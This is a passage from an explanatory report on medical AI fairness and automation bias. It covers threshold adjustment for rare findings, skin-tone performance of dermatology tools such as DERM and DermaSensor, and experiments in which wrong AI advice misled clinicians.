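The gaps are easier to overlook for rare diseases. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined the 13 rarest of 40 findings in the Boston collection. They set the thresholds with a standard method, then lowered those for the rare findings to help whichever group the model served worst, without changing the scores.

| Rare findings missed | Standard thresholds | Lowered thresholds |
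|---|---|---|
| All patients | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| Worst-served sex | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| Worst-served age group | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Worst-served race | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Worst-served insurance group | 90.2% | 81.9% |
| Alerts for rare findings per 100 examinations | 6.4 | 19.3 |

The model Pham and colleagues tested missed most rare findings in every group, so rarity was a bigger problem than group membership. Lowering the thresholds tripled the number of alerts radiologists would have to check. A middle setting looks like a better compromise because it gave 44% of the improvement with about 5% of the extra alerts. It missed 81.1% of rare findings and produced 7.1 alerts per 100 examinations. The researchers tested only one type of model and don't recommend using it on patients.

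### Stated race and sex

Researchers can test a language model for bias by changing only a patient's stated race or sex. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 radiology cases, each in eight versions that differed only in race and sex. With basic instructions, there were ten significant differences in accuracy across the versions. When the models were told to reason step by step, there were none, although overall accuracy did not change significantly. A hospital that compared the two sets of instructions only by average accuracy would have had no reason to choose the step-by-step ones.

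Black patients had the lower accuracy in four of the ten instances. With four racial groups, an even spread would give each group two or three, so this is weak evidence that Black patients fared worst. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Some of the bias comes from the description of the patient rather than the scan. According to *Hearsay* (2026), vision-language models still produce diagnoses when they receive no image, for example because the hospital's software failed to retrieve it, and these diagnoses vary with how the patient is described.

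### Cases where the software narrows a gap

An algorithm can also do better than doctors' methods for a disadvantaged group. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) discusses one that Pierson and colleagues developed for knee arthritis. In the United States, Black patients and people with lower incomes report more knee pain than others whose X-rays look equally bad. Doctors judge the X-rays on a scale that researchers developed in the 1960s using white British patients. Pierson and colleagues instead trained their algorithm to predict the pain that patients reported, using data from a group that was 20% Black. The algorithm accounted for much more of the difference in pain than the scale did.

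Doctors use the scale to decide who is offered surgery, so the algorithm could make more Black patients eligible. Training on outcomes that patients report avoids reproducing doctors' judgments, but it doesn't work for conditions patients can't report, such as a tumour they don't know about. Nobody has established which features of the knee the algorithm uses.

Other tests have found no gap. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, a test at a London hospital trust, found no significant difference by sex in how well a commercial program detected blood clots in the lungs. The researchers could not test for differences by ethnicity because some ethnic groups had fewer than five patients with clots.

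### Four responses to a group that does worse

The hospital in the opening example could withhold the AI from everybody, use it for everybody, or use it only for the large group. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) compares these options, which it calls delayed, expedited and selective deployment. The hospital could also set a minimum standard, or floor, that the AI must meet in each group.

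| | Errors in large group (9,000 patients) | Errors in small group (1,000 patients) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold from everybody | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Use for everybody | 540 | 160 | 7% |
| Use for large group only | 540 | 100 | 6.4% |

Using the AI for everybody is worse for the small group than using it selectively, and no better for the large one. It makes sense only if the hospital can't tell in advance who belongs to the small group, or if sorting patients would cause more harm than the 60 extra errors. The hospital may well be unable to tell when the group is defined by a hidden subtype of disease. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter often don't match the patient details developers have on record.

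A gap between groups is not in itself a reason to exclude anybody. If the AI erred in 9% of the small group, it would serve them less well than the large group, but better than their doctors do. Excluding them to avoid a gap would add ten errors. Vandersluis and Savulescu would also offer a tool that is less accurate for a group if it still does that group more good than harm, with accuracy figures specific to the group.

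Vandersluis and Savulescu recommend **selective use**, which means withholding a tool from a group when it would do that group more harm than good. Their clearest example is breast cancer, which has about one male patient for every 100 women. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built a widely used program that predicts how women with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. It draws on the records of almost a million women and leaves men out. Vandersluis and Savulescu defend this, arguing that men are no worse off than before, that predictions based on scarce male data could have harmed them, and that waiting for enough data would have denied the program to a much larger number of women.

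Vandersluis and Savulescu find selective use a harder case when the excluded group has suffered historic injustice, as with skin cancer tools that work less well on dark skin. One objection is that such a tool resembles an emergency room that turns people away because of their race. They reply that a hospital could admit those patients tomorrow by changing its policy, whereas nobody can build an accurate tool without the data. They concede that the distinction is not clean, since the data may be missing because researchers made too little effort to reach these patients. They would therefore pair selective use with extra services for the excluded group, openness about the gap, and an urgent commitment to collect the data, backed by regulation and public money if necessary.

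The argument for selective use also assumes that excluded patients receive the same care as before. If the AI takes over nine-tenths of the cases, doctors may have more time for the remaining tenth, or the hospital may employ fewer doctors. With fewer doctors, the number of errors could rise above the 100 in the table.

**A floor for each group** could require the AI to do no worse than the group's present doctors, which here means an error rate of at most 10%. If failing to meet the floor in one group blocks the tool for everybody, the hospital is back to 1,000 errors until the developer improves the AI's performance in the small group. If it blocks the tool only for the group concerned, the floor is a rule for selective use. The advantage of a floor is that the hospital sets the standard before anyone has seen the results. But a floor can protect only groups that somebody thought to define,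 and a small group may have too few patients for a reliable test.

### Comparing within a group or between groups

Behind these choices is a disagreement about whether to compare groups with each other or to compare each group's care with the alternative available to that group. Sabuncu and colleagues (2025) argue for putting diagnostic accuracy first. Applied within each group, that principle favours the 6.4% option, which gives each group the more accurate reader available to it. In a reply, Tan and Benos (2025) agree that accuracy is essential but say that prioritising it risks oversimplifying questions of fairness, privacy and membership of several groups. Their objection is strongest when the accuracy figures come from biased labels. It is weaker when the comparison is well measured, because a patient gains little from a fair process that gets her diagnosis wrong.

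The same reasoning applies to individual patients. In *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, Blunt discusses a question from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who asked whether anyone would want to ban an AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate when the human alternative cures 80%. Blunt answers that it depends on which patients each fails to cure. If both fail on the most severe tumours, but the AI cures more of them, every patient should choose the AI. But if the AI fails on unusually shaped tumours and the human on small ones, a patient with a large, unusually shaped tumour should choose the human. A hospital that matched patients to surgeons accordingly could cure more than 90% of them.

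The human figure is also an average over many surgical teams, some of which may already cure more than 90% of patients. Blunt warns that a human team may be biased against the same patients as the AI, in which case sending those patients to the human team would not help. Without evidence about which patients the AI and the human teams each fail, the overall rates are still the best guide, and the AI's is better.

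Grote and Keeling would judge fairness by the final decision rather than by the algorithm's output. An algorithm that is less accurate for one group may not harm that group if doctors know this and correct for it, and an algorithm with equal error rates can still lead to unequal care. They cite an experiment on criminal justice in which people shown the same risk score judged Black defendants more harshly than white ones. They knew of no similar medical study, so it is unclear how often either happens in medicine.

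Equal error rates also conflict with other kinds of equality when a disease is more common in one group. Grote and Keeling explain that if an imperfect algorithm's alarms are equally reliable in both groups, its rates of missed disease or of false alarms must differ between them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw a version of this in models that were more likely to miss disease in a sick young patient than in a sick old one. Yet a young patient given an all-clear was more likely to be healthy than an old one, because so few young patients were ill.

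### When equalising helps nobody

Philosophers call it levelling down when equality comes from making some people worse off without making anyone better off. In the example, withholding the AI from everyone would do this if it could be used for the large group alone. The small group would have 100 errors either way, but the large group would have 900 instead of 540.

Changing a group's threshold usually affects mainly that group. In the invented case of groups A and B, lowering B's threshold finds more of its sick patients but also causes more false alarms in that group, while group A loses nothing except perhaps some of the radiologists' time. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how group B's patients fare. There are also practical obstacles. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that a hospital would need to know each patient's group, that people describe their own race inconsistently,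 and that the number of thresholds multiplies as groups overlap.

This method cannot always equalise the rates of both missed disease and false alarms across groups. If the model separates sick from healthy patients less well in one group at every threshold, the only way to match the groups is to make the better-served group's results worse, for instance by replacing some of its answers with random ones. This would harm those patients without helping the others.

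The best argument for withholding a tool from everybody is that it puts pressure on the developer. A company that can already sell its product for nine-tenths of patients may see little reason to collect data on the rest. If the AI could eventually reach an error rate of 6% in the small group as well, then for every 10,000 patients seen, having it a year sooner would spare that group 40 errors, while a year's delay would lead to 360 more errors in the large group. Each year of delay would have to bring the small group's version forward by nine years to prevent as many errors as it caused. Making data collection a condition of sale would put pressure on the developer without causing those extra errors.

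## Skin disease tools and skin tone

Some English hospitals let a program called DERM clear suspicious moles without a dermatologist looking at them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's National Health Service on treatments and devices. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows this use for most patients, but recommends that a health professional check the result when the patient has black or brown skin. This resembles the selective use that Vandersluis and Savulescu recommend, except that nobody knows whether DERM does worse for patients with black or brown skin.

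### What the tools see and how researchers grade skin tone

Some skin disease tools work from an ordinary photograph, often taken on a phone. Others need a dermoscopic image, a magnified view taken through a special lens. The simplest tools return a score for how likely a lesion is to be malignant, while others name a disease. Developers have trained many of these tools mainly on images of moles and skin cancers, with few images of eczema or ringworm.

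Researchers usually grade skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale. *CAMEO* (2026) describes its six types, which range from very pale skin that burns in the sun without tanning (type I) to dark brown or black skin that does not burn (type VI). The scale records how skin reacts to sunlight, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that it was not designed as a general measure of skin tone. Experts who advised NICE preferred spectrophotometry, which uses an instrument to measure the pigment in the skin.

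Studies also draw the line between light and dark skin in different places. Type IV counts as dark in the DermaSensor trial and as light in the largest experiment on doctors, both described below. A good result for "darker skin" may therefore come mostly from patients with type IV skin.

### Published models on dark skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, tested three published programs on 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics. Doctors had biopsied every lesion, so the researchers could compare the programs' answers with laboratory diagnoses. For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), the researchers looked for one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age. The set included 48 cancers on dark skin and 49 on light skin. Each program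 kept the threshold that had suited its original test images.

| | AUC on original test images | AUC on the Stanford photographs | Cancers found, light skin | Cancers found, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 69% | 23% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | few | few |
| Three dermatologists, majority vote | – | 0.72 | 72% | 59% |

DeepDerm found about 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin. Its AUC on dark skin was 0.50, no better than chance. HAM 10000 classified most lesions as benign regardless of skin tone, because its threshold did not suit the new photographs.

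Skin tone was only part of the problem. Every lesion had looked doubtful enough to biopsy, and many were uncommon diseases that were rare or absent in the programs' training images. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out the uncommon diseases, the AUCs rose to between 0.64 and 0.74, still well below the original scores. With those diseases excluded, ModelDerm, whose training images included Asian as well as white patients, did no worse on dark skin than on light.

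The researchers also trained two of the programs further on the Stanford photographs, which closed the gap, but neither program regained its original score. DeepDerm's AUC became 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark, and HAM 10000's became 0.74 and 0.77.

The dermatologists' results matter as much as the programs'. They missed 28% of the cancers on light skin and 41% on dark skin. Among common diseases the gap was wider, at 7% on light skin and 38% on dark. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, which textbooks rarely show. The dermatologists saw only photographs and would probably do better examining patients in person.

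The retrained programs did better than the dermatologists on dark skin, but a program could do that and still miss many cancers. If a hospital required only that a program match its doctors in each group, as the floor described in the previous section does, it could accept one that missed 41% of cancers on dark skin. A second program may not catch those cancers either, since Toups and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped most on the darkest skin.

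### Newer models and unfamiliar diseases

Results from newer models are less consistent. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) ran four models on the Stanford photographs. Balanced accuracy (here, the average of sensitivity and specificity) differed by 10 to 18 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served skin tones, but the worst-served group was the lightest for one model and the darkest for another.

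Kunwor and colleagues call this gap comparatively small, though 10 points would matter to patients if it were real. Their experiment doesn't settle whether skin tone affected the model's performance. The test had only 55 to 77 photographs per group, and the gap is the best group's score minus the worst group's, which can't be negative, so even a model that performed equally well on all groups would probably have shown a gap.

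The finding about disease is firmer. A skin cancer model had a balanced accuracy of 62% on the kinds of lesion it was trained on, and 21% on a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions, where guessing would give about 14%. If such a model failed at a clinic that mostly treats infections and eczema, staff could therefore blame skin tone, even though training on more varied skin tones would not have fixed the problem.

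In other tests, AI tools still do worst on the darkest skin. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that two medical image-and-text models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, did worst on type VI skin, with 28.1% and 9.8% of diagnoses correct. The test photographs come from online atlases, whose labels Daneshjou and colleagues consider unreliable. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled 18 studies, found an AUC of about 0.88 overall but lower accuracy on skin types IV to VI, in community clinics, and on smartphone images.

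The strongest general-purpose models may do better, but published tests often leave them out. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) covers only 78 cases and omits three companies' flagship models because of cost and access.

### DERM in the English NHS

UK dermatology services receive about 1.2 million referrals a year, according to NICE. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be cancer. Meanwhile, people with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait longer for an appointment.

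DERM, made by Skin Analytics, sorts the urgent referrals. Hospital staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, and the program assigns it to one of seven classes, from melanoma to benign. If the lesion has features of more than one class, DERM reports the most serious. A patient with a benign result leaves the urgent pathway and receives advice on what to do if the lesion changes. A dermatologist reviews the images for any other result. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes the program as authorised to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight.

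Between April 2020 and November 2023, DERM assessed 85,955 lesions in 72,390 people. The company reports that DERM found 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. Those figures are based on only 27,747 of the lesions, about a third, which a recent version of DERM had assessed and which had a usable final diagnosis.

In 10,000 urgent referrals with 600 cancers, a test with 97% sensitivity would miss 18 cancers, and one with 95% sensitivity would miss 30. NICE's outside assessors estimated that if DERM alone found 95% of cancers, a professional's review would raise this to about 98%, which would leave 12 missed. They also estimated that DERM without review could roughly halve the number of eligible lesions that go to a dermatologist on the urgent pathway. About a quarter of lesions are not eligible, for example because they are covered by hair or under a nail.

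Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists on the same lesions.

| | Cancers found by DERM | Cancers found by dermatologists | Harmless lesions cleared by DERM | Harmless lesions cleared by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists judging images (DERM-005) | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients (DERM-003) | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, which is weaker than evidence that it is as sensitive. The uncertainty range for DERM's 94.0% sensitivity runs from 84.7% to 98.1%, and neither study tested for equivalence. In DERM-003, a single dermatologist's diagnosis was treated as correct for lesions that were not biopsied.

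Review by a professional also takes time. At two hospital trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's decisions to discharge, and the review used up much of the time that DERM had saved. DERM had missed at most 4% of the cancers there, so nearly all of the lesions in the overturned decisions must have been harmless.

NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), a draft, recommended more research before any NHS use. The final guidance of May 2025 allowed the AI tool DERM to be used for three years while the company collects evidence. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) calls for evidence on how DERM affects waiting times, biopsies and appointments, and on how accurate it is on skin types V and VI. When NICE revised the plan in March 2026, it reclassified the comparison with dermatologists who judge images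 as supporting rather than essential evidence. Evidence on accuracy on dark skin remained essential, and NICE still rates it as limited.

Skin Analytics tells hospitals that the recommended review for black and brown skin is "guidance only" and that they can consider it locally, which weakens the safeguard for these patients. The company also argues that professionals are less accurate on dark skin and more often put Black and Asian patients on routine waiting lists, which can last up to 12 months. If so, these patients could gain a lot from a program that works equally well on all skin, and a rule that withholds it would deny them that benefit. A review that can add referrals but not cancel them would preserve most of the benefit, though harmless lesions would take up more appointments.

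### Too few cancers to measure misses

The share of patients with black skin was 0% in DERM-003 and 1% in DERM-005. The company's more recent data on skin types V and VI showed no missed cancers, but NICE stressed that the numbers were small. Melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, another dangerous skin cancer, are 20 to 30 times more likely in white people. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in Black and Asian people.

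These rates make the error in this group very hard to measure. If 6% of the 27,747 lesions with known outcomes were cancers, there were about 1,660 cancers, and 0.5% of those is about eight. Even if DERM found all eight, its true miss rate could be as high as 31%. A study would need about 60 cancers, with none missed, to show that the rate is below 5%.

A UK-wide register might collect 60 DERM-eligible skin cancers in people with type V or VI skin within a year or so. The UK's urgent referrals include about 43,000 skin cancers a year, of which up to 216 are in Black and Asian people, though some of these patients don't have type V or VI skin and some of their lesions aren't eligible for DERM. Collecting 60 from one company's customers would take far longer.

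Missed cancers are also discovered late, because a patient wrongly told that a lesion is benign leaves the urgent pathway, and the mistake is recorded only when the cancer has grown enough that the patient returns. People with dark skin are already diagnosed later and have worse outcomes.

DERM's accuracy figures also exclude lesions on the palms and soles, which it can't assess. These lesions are more common in people from Black and Asian groups and carry a higher risk of cancer. Hospitals typically send patients with them straight to a dermatologist, so DERM doesn't decide these cases, but these patients don't benefit from it either.

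### DermaSensor in the United States

In January 2024, the FDA authorised DermaSensor, a handheld optical probe that a doctor uses on a lesion. FDA's *DEN230008* (2024) limits it to patients aged 40 and above whose lesions already look suspicious, and to physicians without training in skin cancer. The device gives these physicians a second opinion on whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist and, unlike DERM, can't clear anyone on its own.

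The main trial included 1,005 patients with 1,579 biopsied lesions, 224 of them malignant, at 22 primary care sites in the United States and Australia. DermaSensor reports that the device found 95.5% of the cancers and missed about 10, while the study's doctors found 83.0% and missed about 38.

The device's specificity was 20.7%, meaning it cleared about 280 of the 1,355 harmless lesions and flagged the other 1,075. It misclassified about 69% of all lesions. Like the triage test in the first section, which had a similar average error, the device could still be useful. Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears handheld, AI-powered optical probe to evaluate lesions for skin cancer* describes a separate study in which doctors missed 18% of cancers without the device and 9% with it. But a device that flags nearly everything will find most cancers even if it is poor at telling them from harmless lesions, and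 too many false alarms can make it useless. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that an earlier device, MelaFind, had a specificity of 10% and left the market because it led to unnecessary biopsies.

DermaSensor's evidence includes more patients with darker skin than DERM's. OncoTherapy Network's *FDA Clears Non-Invasive AI Device for Skin Cancer Detection* reports that 28% of patients had skin of types IV to VI, that this group had 48 cancers, and that accuracy varied little between the groups. If the device found 46 of the 48 cancers, its true sensitivity in this group could be from about 86% to 99%. The group could also include very few people with type VI skin.

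The FDA authorised the device on condition that the company test it further in patients from groups representative of the US population, according to Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation*. Testing after authorisation makes sense for a rare cancer, since no trial of practical size could have established the device's accuracy in these groups first. Until the results arrive, doctors are using the device on patients for whom its accuracy is uncertain.

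### How users change the result

A program that is equally accurate on all skin can still widen the gap in diagnostic accuracy between patients with light and dark skin. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) showed photographs of inflammatory skin diseases to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. Each doctor could give up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one 38% of the time for dermatologists and 19% for primary care doctors. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI). The gap was seven points for primary care doctors who saw mostly white patients.

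The doctors then saw a suggestion from one of two AI systems. The first was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones. The second was the same system after the researchers corrected most of its mistakes by hand, to imitate a future model that was right 84% of the time. With the weaker system, dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 36% of the time instead of 27%, and primary care doctors' 22% instead of 13%. But the accuracy gap between skin tones grew by five percentage points for primary care doctors, while it did not grow significantly for dermatologists.

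On those averages, primary care doctors still became more accurate on dark skin, though less than on light skin. By the within-group standard from the previous section, the advice helped both groups of patients. Groh and colleagues suggest that the advice made doctors consider diagnoses they couldn't rule out, and that primary care doctors know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. The screen design also affected accuracy: reversing the order of the buttons for accepting or ignoring the advice lowered the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnosis by 12 points, more than the weaker system had added.

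In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues found that AI advice narrowed doctors' gap between skin tones from 4.5 to 2.7 points. The 153 primary care doctors in the study diagnosed rashes and other conditions with a system that was right about 79% of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference from Groh's earlier experiment to the AI's accuracy, since Groh's system was right only 47% of the time. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different images and systems.

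In the same study, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with and without AI. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images. Its help raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Some participants saw a language model's explanation of the AI's answer, which made them follow the AI more closely. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. Without an explanation, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong.

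Wrong advice had almost no effect on the doctors. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports the lead author's explanation that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use it to form one. A simpler reason is also that the doctors' first diagnosis, made without AI, was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few right answers that wrong advice could change. Medical students, who did the same task, deferred to the AI more than the doctors did, which suggests that expertise gives some protection.

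Lay users who see a language model's explanations gain 13.4 points of accuracy when the AI is right and lose 21.1 when it is wrong, so the AI must be right about 61% of the time for them to break even. This assumes that they would trust a less accurate AI just as much. An app that was right on 85% of images of light skin and 55% of images of dark skin would then make its users about 8 points more accurate on light skin and 2 points less accurate on dark skin. If a tenth of the images showed dark skin, users' overall accuracy would still rise by about 7 points.

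## How AI advice changes clinicians' attention and judgment

The people without medical training who judged moles with an AI's help became much less accurate when the AI was wrong. Wrong advice can also mislead clinicians, even though they have more knowledge to fall back on. Automation complacency means checking less carefully because an automated system is also checking. For example, a radiologist who knows that software has also checked a mammogram may look at it less closely and not notice a small cancer. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation that is wrong. In this case, the radiologist may notice the cancer but dismiss it because the software rated the scan as normal.

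A count of errors can't show whether a clinician overlooked a cancer or saw it and dismissed it, because she misses it either way. Slowing her down won't prevent the error if she saw the cancer and dismissed it. Researchers don't all use the terms this way. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* classes both as automation bias. It separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt.

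### How complacency and bias develop

Clinicians become complacent about AI advice because it is usually right. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 30 of them with cancer, and the software misses 10% of cancers. She will come across only three of its misses in a year, while on thousands of other scans she will check a clear result and find it was right. She learns that checking rarely changes anything, so when she has a long list of scans to read, the obvious way to save time is to spend less on the ones the software has cleared. More accurate software makes this worse, because she sees its mistakes even less often.

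If AI advice appears before the doctor has looked at the patient or the scan, it becomes the first explanation she considers, and she may read ambiguous signs as support for it. Aviation research first described this tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contrary information, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when the AI's output is harder to check. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a trial registration, lists fatigue on long shifts and the feeling that responsibility is shared as other factors.

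### Experiments with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

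| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists, with an average of more than 15 years' experience, lost almost half of their accuracy when the AI suggested a wrong rating instead of the correct one. Part of that gap is the help they got from correct suggestions, and because every scan came with a suggestion, the experiment can't show how they would have done alone. A wrong rating is also not always a missed cancer, since the scale has several categories.

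Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of scans for weak, bulging spots in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated it as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The study had only nine readers.

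Another 2023 experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan, compared wrong advice with no advice. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 572 clinicians in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure. They were right 73% of the time without AI. A standard model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% when it explained its output. A model that the researchers had made systematically biased lowered it to 61.7%, and adding explanations did not significantly improve the result (63.9%). Without explanations, the biased model reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, almost four times the 2.9 points that the standard model added. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be biased in this way.

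Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

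The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The accuracy of their leading diagnosis was 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, so the average loss includes some physicians who may never have seen an error. The trial had no untrained group, so the training course may have reduced the harm without preventing it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes earlier experiments on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable.

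The Pakistani trial, like the one by Dratsch and colleagues, compared clinicians' performance after wrong advice with their performance after right advice. A hospital deciding whether to introduce a tool needs to compare wrong advice with no advice, and the loss in performance is usually smaller in that comparison.

### A trial in which the AI was rarely wrong

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested a model that reads microscope images of lung tissue. Eight pathologists each judged 658 cases twice, once with the model's output and once without, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it, and their median time per case fell from 95 to 76 seconds.

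The pathologists' diagnosis changed from wrong to right in 477 pairs and from right to wrong in 32. In 12 of the 32, or 0.2% of all pairs, the pathologist had adopted a wrong answer from the AI. That seems hard to reconcile with the large losses in the other experiments, but the share of readings that wrong advice spoils is the product of three numbers:

spoiled readings = *w* × *r* × *s*

Here *w* is how often the advice is wrong, *r* is how often the clinician would have been right without the advice in those cases, and *s* is how often a clinician who would have been right switches to the wrong answer.

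In the lung trial, the AI was wrong in only 120 readings (*w* = 2.3%). The pathologists had already made the same mistake unaided in 81 of these, so they could have been right alone in at most 39, which makes *r* 33% or less. They switched to the AI's wrong answer in 12 of those 39, so *s* was at least 31%. The pathologists were therefore susceptible to wrong advice, but they seldom received it, and when they did, they had usually made the same mistake on their own.

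Planted errors raise both *w* and *r*. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong, which raises *w*. Planted errors can also fall on easy cases, where clinicians would have been right, which raises *r*. If the lung model had been wrong in 30% of cases of average difficulty and the pathologists had switched just as often, wrong advice would have spoiled about 8% of readings instead of 0.2%. Planted errors can also make *s* too low, because readers who see a mistake in about every third case have reason to become suspicious. Experiments with planted errors can show whether clinicians follow wrong advice, but not how often this happens in hospitals. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers in a 2026 mammography experiment with a 30% error rate made the same point.

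No patient's care depended on the answers in any of these experiments, so doctors in a clinic have more reason to be careful, but they usually have less time.

The 0.2% might not hold for the same model on other tasks. When Guo and colleagues ran it on consecutive patients, it wrongly predicted that cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 patients whose nodes were clear. Pathologists did not use these predictions in the trial. If a hospital showed them to pathologists, wrong advice would be about as common as in the planted-error experiments.

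### Where radiologists look

Eye-tracking can help separate complacency from bias. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms again with a commercial program that marks suspicious areas. The program's errors were real, but the researchers chose the cases so that it had missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

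On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six. They also looked at fewer points per second, 0.44 instead of 0.47. That is consistent with complacency, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed almost half the cancers they had found without AI. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, which would be bias rather than complacency.

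Without AI, the readers wrongly flagged most of the healthy women in the false-alarm cases, with a median specificity of 21%. That rose to 39% with AI, perhaps because low suspicion scores on some of the program's marks reassured the readers.

Looking less at part of a scan is not always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and became more accurate overall. Their reading time was about the same, at 30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without, according to *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*. This focus saves effort as long as the AI marks the right places, but it makes radiologists less likely to look at a cancer elsewhere.

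### Scans that the software has labelled normal

The largest body of evidence from real clinics comes from Germany's breast screening programme. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues analysed scans from 461,818 women in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). The AI software tagged 57% of the scans as normal. Radiologists who used it saw the tag in their list before they opened a scan, and could read the tagged scans one after another. The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds for scans the software left unclassified.

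Scans tagged normal are also easier to read, so radiologists might have read them faster even without the tag. The researchers could not measure how long radiologists took to read scans without AI.

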